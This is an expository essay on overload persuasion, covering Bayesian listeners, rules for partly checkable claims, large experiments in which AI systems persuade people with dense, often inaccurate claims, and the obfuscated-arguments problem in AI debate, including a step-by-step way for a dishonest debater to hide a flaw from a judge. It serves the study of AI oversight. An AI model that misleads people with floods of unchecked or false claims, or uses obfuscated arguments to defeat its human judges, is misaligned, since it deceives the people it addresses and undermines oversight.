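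The market also shows why she should ask, before she opens the report, whether it would persuade her even if its recommendation were bad. Suppose that any competent 400-page report, for or against a project, raises her confidence in its recommendation from 50% to 90%. Someone who knew this could buy shares in each recommendation from her at 50 cents, wait for her to read the report, and sell them back at 90 cents. He would profit whether or not the recommendations were good. If she can predict that a report will persuade her whatever the truth is, reading it can't justify the change in her confidence.

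Logical induction can't help the councillor in a single evening, though. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm wastes computing power. It also provides no way to choose what to think about, and the councillor's main problem is choosing which pages to check.

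The listener's task is even harder when the speaker has an aim, because she also has to work out why he said what he did. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* sketches a proof, labelled "Theorem(/Conjecture)", that no Bayesian listener can do this while meeting four modest-sounding requirements: considering a rich range of hypotheses, believing that the speaker is honest, avoiding outright contradictions and having beliefs that a computer could calculate. If the proof is right, she could not be an ideal listener even with unlimited time, so she needs a cruder policy.

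### Deferring, sampling and suspending judgement

The councillor can defer to someone who can check more than she can. Suppose a hydrologist with no stake in the project reads the whole report, and her verdicts are right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. If the hydrologist says yes, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the councillor should raise her confidence from 50% to 90%. Ten passed checks of her own raised it only to 75%.

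The hydrologist's advice is worth this much only if the councillor has good grounds for the 90% and the hydrologist read the full report. An expert who skimmed the summary and found it convincing has given the councillor little beyond the summary. Five such experts would add little more than one, because they all rely on the same summary, just as ten arguments can all rely on one forecast. But it is often easier to find out whether one person is reliable than to check 400 pages, so deferring to a suitable person, when one is available, is usually the best policy, even though it may make the councillor less independent.

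If there is no such person, the listener can check a random sample of the arguments, though this works much better for a list of separate benefits than for a long chain of calculations.

She can also suspend judgement and stay near 50%. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell her how to vote. Suppose the barrier costs $9 million and would save the town $12 million if the consultants are right and nothing if they are wrong. Building it pays only if she is more than 75% confident that they are right, so she should vote no at 60% and yes at 90%, and being overloaded would change her vote. If the barrier would save $30 million, the threshold would be 30%, and she should vote yes at 50%, 60% or 90%.

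Postponing the vote helps only if someone uses the time to check something, not if it just makes everyone feel less rushed. In the $12 million case, a council member who thought the project had a 50% chance of working would vote no, and the town would neither gain nor lose. If the council waited for the hydrologist, she would have a 50% chance of saying yes, and building would then be worth 0.9 × $12 million − $9 million, or $1.8 million on average. Her opinion is therefore worth half of that, $900,000, and the council should wait for it if the delay and her fee cost less.

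### Epistemic learned helplessness

A listener who has often fallen for bad arguments may stop listening to arguments at all. The blogger Scott Alexander described this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later republished with slight edits as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained to him that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, and wanted an art of rationality that would make people accept whatever someone had proved to them. Alexander agreed at first, but then decided that this was a terrible idea.

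As a young man, he had read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him just as thoroughly, and this continued for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. They all seemed to have proved their case, but they couldn't all be right.

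Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the archaeology professors. If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, he wrote, its convincingness "provides no evidence either way". In odds form, the likelihood ratio is 1. His reading also suggests how a listener could estimate this ratio. If four incompatible theories each convince her, at least three false ones have done so, which shows that her conviction is weak evidence in that field.

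The same reasoning doesn't support everything he said he would do. He would respond to a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age by refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it was right. But if the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, he should keep the probability he had before, which was presumably small but not zero. He also has no reason on these grounds to ignore a new inscription or a carbon date, which he could ask an archaeologist about.

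He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thought that taking ideas seriously was the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, because politicians and dishonest businessmen could argue them into anything. He gave doctors as a good example because they ignore exciting new studies until someone has repeated and pooled them. He had heard the same person complain both about this caution and about how many medical studies are wrong.

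A law student who commented on the Slate Star Codex essay described a case where refusing to be persuaded seems to have worked. While researching American eugenics, the student found that its supporters had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. He gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether he refused to listen to a strong case or had a better argument. The student admitted that Butler may just have been lucky.

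A listener who rejects every long argument for a surprising conclusion also rejects the correct ones. Alexander accepted this, noting that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people raised among believers in astrology. He added that only people who still take arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

The number of mistakes a listener makes by refusing every argument depends on how many of the conclusions are true. If she hears 100 long arguments and ten have true conclusions, refusing them all gives ten mistakes and accepting them all gives 90. If she checks one claim in each, with the same 95% and 85% pass rates as before, and accepts the arguments that pass, she makes about 77 mistakes, because most of the bad arguments pass. Refusing them all is therefore the best of these policies for someone reading pseudohistory. But if 70 of the 100 conclusions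 are true, as might be the case with reports a councillor gets from competent staff, refusing them all gives 70 mistakes and accepting them all gives 30.

### Rules for accepting a claim one can only partly check

A listener may do better by deciding in advance what would persuade her. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses a speaker who wants the listener to say yes regardless of the truth, when she can check only part of what he says.

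One of their cases is like that of a job applicant who has had two previous jobs. His performance in each is scored between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1. The applicant knows both scores, but the employer has time to call only one of his former bosses. If she ignores what he says and calls the first boss, hiring him only when that score is at least 1/2, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

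She does better if she lets the applicant choose which boss she calls but requires a score of at least 2/3. She is then wrong only one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. She needs the higher threshold because he will pick the boss from his better job. If she asked for only 1/2, she would be wrong a quarter of the time again, because she would hire people with one decent job and one terrible one. By analogy, the councillor can let the consultants point her to their best chapter, but she should then require it to be impressive, not just sound.

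Letting the speaker choose which fact to check doesn't help when no single fact is informative on its own. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. The judge can't detect a contradiction from one testimony alone. He should make the lawyer state what both witnesses said before the lawyer knows which one will be checked, and then pick one at random. If the testimonies agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one, so the judge catches him at least half the time. With ten equally likely versions of each testimony, this rule is wrong 5% of the time, while the best rule without randomness is wrong 9% of the time.

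Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who can check only one of two facts never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. Let d be the share of requests that deserve a yes. If she refuses every request, she is wrong with probability d. If she checks one of the two facts at random, a speaker who doesn't deserve a yes has to lie about at least one and gets away with it at most half the time, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2. The smaller of these two probabilities is never more than 1/3.

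This guarantee becomes almost useless when there are many claims. Suppose the councillor can check ten of 100. A speaker who lies about only one of them will go undetected 90% of the time, and by the same reasoning the councillor can then guarantee only that she is wrong at most about 47% of the time. She could keep that figure to at most 50% without reading anything, by always accepting or always refusing, depending on the usual quality of the reports.

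When the speaker chooses which evidence to show, it helps the listener to accept only certain combinations of facts. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), five facts are each equally likely to support the speaker or not, and the listener wants to say yes if at least three do. The speaker can show her only two. If she accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where exactly two facts support him.

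She can cut this to 4 in 32 by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only a pair from the same group. If three or more facts support the speaker, at least two of them are in the same group, so he can always persuade her when he should. If only two support him, they are in the same group in four of the ten cases. No rule does better. The groups can be arbitrary, as long as she chooses them without knowing which facts support him. In the paper's example, the facts concern Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, and the listener accepts two women or two men but not one of each.

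The councillor could similarly name the two pages of evidence she wants in a report before the consultants choose any. But these models have a fixed number of facts, and a speaker who can keep adding new ones could eventually fill any group. Her rule would have to limit both which facts count and how many the consultants may offer.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, when there are finitely many possible cases and the listener chooses between yes and no, the speaker can behave in a sensible way that gives her a reason to keep to the best rule even after hearing the speaker. The result can fail when she has three options. A council that can approve a barrier, reject it or send the report back for more work may therefore announce a good rule and later have a reason to break it.

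The listener also cannot always assume that a speaker has shown her his best facts. *Selected Facts* analyses a model close to that of the job applicant and finds that, in the equilibrium most favourable to the speaker, he sometimes holds back his strongest fact. The listener then has to allow that his case may be better than it looks.

Making messages easier to check may not leave listeners better informed, because a speaker who addresses many people can adapt. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models an audience whose members each decide whether verifying a public message is worth the effort. A message that leaves people nearly certain prompts more of them to check it, which reduces the speaker's gain. In this model, when checking becomes easier, the speaker's best response is to send a less informative message. If a town's residents could check its flood reports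 with half the effort, the consultants who write them might make them less informative.

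## Experiments on whether the number of claims persuades

If consultants could have found ten arguments for either side, hearing ten for one side should not change what a listener believes. Experiments can show whether people behave this way. In older experiments, psychologists gave readers a message with either a few arguments or several. In newer ones, AI systems argue with thousands of people and researchers count the claims.

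### Three arguments or nine

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message with two or six arguments for a position. She also varied whether the communicator was likable and whether the readers expected to discuss the topic at a later session. Those who expected to discuss it changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the communicator was likable. The other readers changed their opinions more when the communicator was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference.

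Four years later, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo varied the number of arguments, their quality and how much the issue mattered to the reader. This time, number did affect people who weren't reading carefully. According to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Someone who assumes long messages are strong can do this without weighing the arguments. Wood and colleagues thought quality should matter little to such a person, because noticing a bad argument often takes careful reading.

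Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explained results like these with two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the number of arguments or the source's expertise or attractiveness. People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to evaluate the message. Someone who badly wants to get the answer right but can't evaluate the arguments, like the councillor with 400 pages to read in one evening, may have to rely on cues.

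Most of the later tests concerned the quality of arguments rather than their number. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), undergraduates read strong or weak arguments for a position they disagreed with. The quality of the arguments mattered more when the issue affected the students personally, and the expertise of the source mattered more when it didn't. A conference paper, *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), lists many studies that confirmed the finding about quality, but those studies used Petty and Cacioppo's own test materials, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

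Those materials also leave it unclear what careful readers were responding to. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, point out that an argument can be strong because the result it promises is very desirable or because it makes that result seem more probable. They varied desirability and probability separately and found that arguments promising more desirable results were more persuasive. A reader can see that a dry basement would be nice without checking whether the flood barrier would keep it dry, so even people who prefer strong arguments may not be checking much.

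The two-route theory also has critics. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff pooled earlier studies of how supporting information affects attitudes. He preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory that people's capacity for attention increases as a task demands more of it.

It isn't clear why the number of arguments influenced uninvolved readers in 1984 but not in 1980. Perhaps six arguments don't seem like many, or perhaps Chaiken's readers had an easier cue in how likable the communicator was.

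Neither experiment tested overload. Most people can think about nine arguments in a few minutes, and the uninvolved readers probably could have done so but had no reason to. Chaiken's involved readers may have reasoned well, since six good arguments usually support a conclusion better than two.

A much larger experiment with written messages found no reliable link between length and persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and tested them on 25,982 adults. Messages from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. Neither word count nor emotional or moral language reliably predicted which models were more persuasive. The only reliable predictor was whether the models wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the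 side they had been given. But the messages were all about 150 to 250 words long, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of quantity. An AI system can make far more claims in a conversation than in a message of that length.

### Nineteen models and 466,769 claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

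In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out the person's views before arguing. The most successful prompt, which told it to present a lot of facts and evidence, moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The prompts about moral values and drawing out people's views did worse than the basic one.

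Hackenburg and colleagues then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.87).

Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, a range from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint, had reported a correlation of 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The interval is so wide partly because the analysis compares eight prompts rather than individual people.

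Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, they can be confident that asking for facts made the models more persuasive. The extra claims are less certain to be the cause, because a model told to present evidence may also sound more authoritative or stick more closely to the subject.

Another result suggests that persuasion depends on much more than the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The first model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. For the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15. At 0.30 points a claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Either each claim added much more persuasion in these conversations, or the second model mostly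 chose replies for some other quality.

Across all the conditions they tested, though, the researchers estimated that claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The estimate was 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for release.

The persuasive models were also less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web access rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the persuader, the prompt for facts lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62%, while raising the number of claims from fewer than ten per conversation to more than 25. If these averages describe a typical conversation, the prompt raised the number of accurate claims from fewer than eight to at least 15, and the number of inaccurate ones from about two to at least nine.

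The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all the conditions, adjusting for the total number of claims, and found no sign that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion. If falsehoods are only a by-product of making many claims, a persuader with enough true ones might do just as well, but the experiments did not test this.

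### Champion debaters against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of their four experiments concerned British policy issues. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

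The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and earned more if they did well against the AI. They still moved people 6.0 points less than the AI in the same experiment. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders, both lay people and debaters, and the best of them moved people 4.0 points less than the AI.

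The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards, they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

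The other approach was to hold the AI back. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. The researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. Because language models are bad at writing to a set length, they gave each model a new target every day. If E is the intended average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of its conversations already collected, the next target is

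(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

A model that had averaged 56 words in the first 60% of its conversations would get a target of 43.5 words for the rest.

With both limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unlimited AI |
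|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6.

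Limiting the AI lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by six or seven points. They also found the limited AI more human.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The fitted line uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, gained the AI 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a persuader who has already made 37 claims would need to make 37 more to gain another 2.6 points.

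The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did, so padding alone probably isn't enough.

But the limited AI only tied with the coached debaters, even though it made about 12 claims to their 4.6. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have won by roughly 3.6 points, at 2.6 points per doubling. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the debaters either got more persuasion out of each claim or persuaded people in other ways.

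The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that claims persuade whether or not they are accurate. With only 13 groups, the difference isn't strong evidence by itself, since groups that make more claims usually also make a larger number of accurate ones.

Participants' own reports provide better evidence. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. One would expect both results if participants were checking very little.

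In the fourth experiment, professional canvassers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of claims, because participants rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotion and helping them plan to give. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Making many claims may therefore change people's opinions more than their actions.

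Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

### Three reasons more claims might persuade

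Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between three explanations. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved readers seem to have done.

If each added claim persuades a listener a little more, she may be reasoning well. She may know that about 80% of an AI system's claims are accurate and give each one slightly less weight than if she had checked it. The effect is overload persuasion only if she gives the unchecked claims more weight than the system's record justifies, or counts five claims from one study as five separate reasons.

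The second explanation is that a longer list is more likely to include a claim that persuades a given participant, which need not involve overload. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing a participant's mind. The chance that at least one does so is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A participant who worries only about the cost of a policy might ignore everything else, look carefully at the one claim about cost and change her mind for a good reason. The extra claims made her more likely to hear that argument, and she didn't need to check the rest.

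This explanation also fits the diminishing returns, because someone who has already heard the argument she needed will be persuaded little further by another 20. But if this were the main reason, personalisation should have helped a great deal. In some of the 2025 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's opinion and her own explanation of it, which should have made the right argument for her easier to find. Pooled across this method and two more elaborate ones, personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. Perhaps the models could get the same information from the conversation itself, but more likely most people find the same arguments convincing.

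The third explanation is closest to overload. A participant who can't evaluate 37 claims notices how many there are and concludes that the case must be strong. However, psychologists have known about this rule of thumb since the 1980s. If it counts as a bias, the persuader is exploiting a known bias, which one of the four conditions for overload persuasion rules out.

The follow-up gives a small reason to doubt that people were relying mainly on a cue. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions based on cues fade faster than those based on thinking about the arguments. The AI's long, instant replies gave participants less chance to think of objections, so if they were relying mainly on a cue, its effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers'. But the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. Both percentages are small and uncertain, and they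 are also consistent with everyone relying partly on cues.

More than one explanation could apply to the same conversation. For example, a participant might think hard about the first few claims and then simply feel reassured by the remaining 30.

### Whether the listeners were overloaded

None of these experiments measured how many claims a participant could check, but it can be roughly estimated. In a typical conversation, the unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a participant would need eight minutes to read them. If her conversation lasted 14 minutes, the median across the human and AI persuaders, she would have six minutes left to write her own messages and think about 37 claims. That is less than ten seconds per claim, too little time to look anything up.

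A participant talking to the limited AI received only about 350 words and 12 claims. She spent nearly ten minutes waiting for replies, or about 49 seconds per claim. She could have used that time to think of objections, but she may have done something else, such as look at her phone.

The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims or because participants had longer to think about each one. Slowing the AI down without shortening its messages would help separate these explanations. If it stayed as persuasive when it sent 294 words every minute and a half, the amount it wrote would matter more than the speed. If its lead disappeared anyway, participants' lack of time to think would better explain the original lead, unless the slower pace had bored them.

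The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew a good deal about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). We would expect this difference if listeners were overloaded, because knowledge helps people check claims. But the difference doesn't prove that anyone was overloaded, since people who know more may also just have firmer opinions or have heard the arguments before.

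These results also can't establish that being moved by the number of claims is a bias. Participants were rating policies, and there is no correct rating to compare theirs with, so it is unclear whether they moved too far. Someone who goes from 40 to 54 after hearing 37 claims may have been too sceptical before. Participants couldn't pick out the false claims, but they could still have discounted all the claims by the same amount, and it is unclear from their ratings whether they did.

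These experiments also don't test overload alone. Many of the claims were false, and the claims were one-sided because the researchers had told every AI persuader which side to argue for. A councillor who read only accurate statements from both sides might react differently.

A cleaner experiment would use only true claims and a question with a known answer, such as whether an existing flood barrier had saved more than it cost. Some participants would get 12 claims and others 37, and half of each group would get an afternoon to check them. If the longer list persuades more people because they run out of time to check it, it should lose most of its advantage among those who had the afternoon. It should keep that advantage if it persuades by including the one argument each person needed.

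## The obfuscated-arguments problem in AI debate

The people who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders heard only one side and had a few seconds to think about each claim. A second, equally capable AI system could have pointed out the weakest claim, so that they had to check only one claim instead of 37.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems with this kind of help. They were concerned about tasks too complicated for a person to judge. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, but a rater who can't spot a subtle mistake will reward an answer that contains one.

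In AI debate, two copies of a system, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and training makes the system better at winning. After training, people can ask a question and take the first answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting.

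Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and other destinations such as Hawaii, but the debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has no reply. Both want to win, so if Alice can't answer Bob's last point, the judge has some evidence that no good answer exists.

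Human debaters who use spreading win by making more arguments than the other side can answer. In AI debate, refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, so every extra argument gives the opponent another target. Irving and colleagues suggested that when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each piece. An opponent could then attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated it.

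### Settling a long argument with one check

Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. The right answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The judge could test every number, but in a debate the judge needs to test only one.

Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 173. The lower half contains 97 primes and the upper half 75, so at least one of her figures is wrong. If she says 97 and 76, Bob disputes the upper half, and she has to split that half too. After ten splits, they disagree about a single number. Alice might now be claiming that 1,001 is prime, and the judge can work out that it is 7 × 11 × 13.

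Doubling the range adds only one more split. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 splits, while testing every number at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

Irving and colleagues described this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If one AI system shows it a solution, the judge can also handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku.

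If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Researchers hoped that a judge limited to short checks could settle questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read.

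This result assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob always knows which half of the range contains Alice's mistake because he can count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

Their one experiment also gave the debaters an easy task. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. Both programs saw the whole image and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. The experiment therefore didn't show what happens when the honest side knows its opponent is wrong but can't find the error.

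### Debates about physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried out debate with people in every role, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The debaters understood physics well, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer to a judge who didn't. The questions came from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water with or without a bubble.)

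The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Informal debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

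The team changed the rules to prevent this. Each debater had to make an argument of two to four claims, the opponent could object to it, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words, changing what they claimed to have meant as the debate went on. The team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

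Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but not a debater who tells a consistent story without knowing where it goes wrong. Barnes and colleagues had noticed this problem by the end of 2019. Their rules counted an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with a very large argument that was slightly wrong somewhere, even if the opponent was sure it contained a mistake.

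In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and said they had no fix for it. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. In their examples, they saw no easy way to find the mistake without checking every step.

The team had trouble with inattentive judges early on, so it introduced a screening test. The test admitted only people who got at least one easy physics problem wrong and answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly, so the judges were not simply careless.

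The evidence is informal, though. Barnes told Filan (2021), in an interview for the podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had done. The team gave up statistical comparisons early on so it could revise its rules faster. Its work shows that people can build these arguments, but not how often a dishonest debater would win with one.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest argument.

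### How to build an obfuscated argument

Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw in her argument is, or even whether her answer is wrong. Suppose she has to defend the false claim that a flood barrier will survive a severe storm. She looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the barrier were going to survive, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if it weren't. She might choose "the east bank is mostly clay", then argue that this is true and that, if it is, the barrier will survive.

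One of these claims must be wrong, but nobody has drilled into the bank, so Bob doesn't know which. He would attack the claim about clay if it were almost certainly false, and the other claim if it were almost certainly true. But the claim about clay has a 50% chance of being true, so he has no reason to attack one rather than the other.

Whichever claim Bob attacks, Alice defends it in the same way. Barnes and Christiano add that each new claim must be substantial enough to support her answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected a lot of false claims that she can assume in the debate. With enough of those, she can easily make a case for a false answer.

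In formal logic, it is possible to work out exactly where the flaw ends up. Suppose F is false and Alice has to argue for it. She picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In formal logic, an implication is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, and Bob has a 50% chance of guessing which.

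Alice then supports each claim with two more. She uses new statements B and C, each also 50% likely to be true and independent of the others:

- To support A, she claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- To support A ⇒ F, she claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Anyone who accepts both claims in a pair must accept the statement they support, so the reasoning is valid. The four new claims are the leaves of the argument, the claims that nobody has split further.

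If A is false, A ⇒ F is true, and so are both of the leaves that support it, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. The false leaf must then be one of the two that support A, and B determines which one. If B is true, B ⇒ A is false, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is true because its premise is false. If B is false, B ⇒ A is true, so (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is false. If A is true, the false leaf is one of the two that support A ⇒ F, and C determines which one in the same way.

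| A | B or C | The one false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | B true | B ⇒ A | 25% |
| False | B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | 25% |
| True | C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 25% |
| True | C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 25% |

Alice can keep splitting claims for as long as she likes. Splitting a true claim produces two true claims, and splitting a false one produces one true and one false. So there is always exactly one false leaf, and each new level halves the chance that any particular leaf is the false one. At depth ten there are 1,024 leaves. A judge who checked 50 of them at random, and always recognised a false one, would find it only about 5% of the time.

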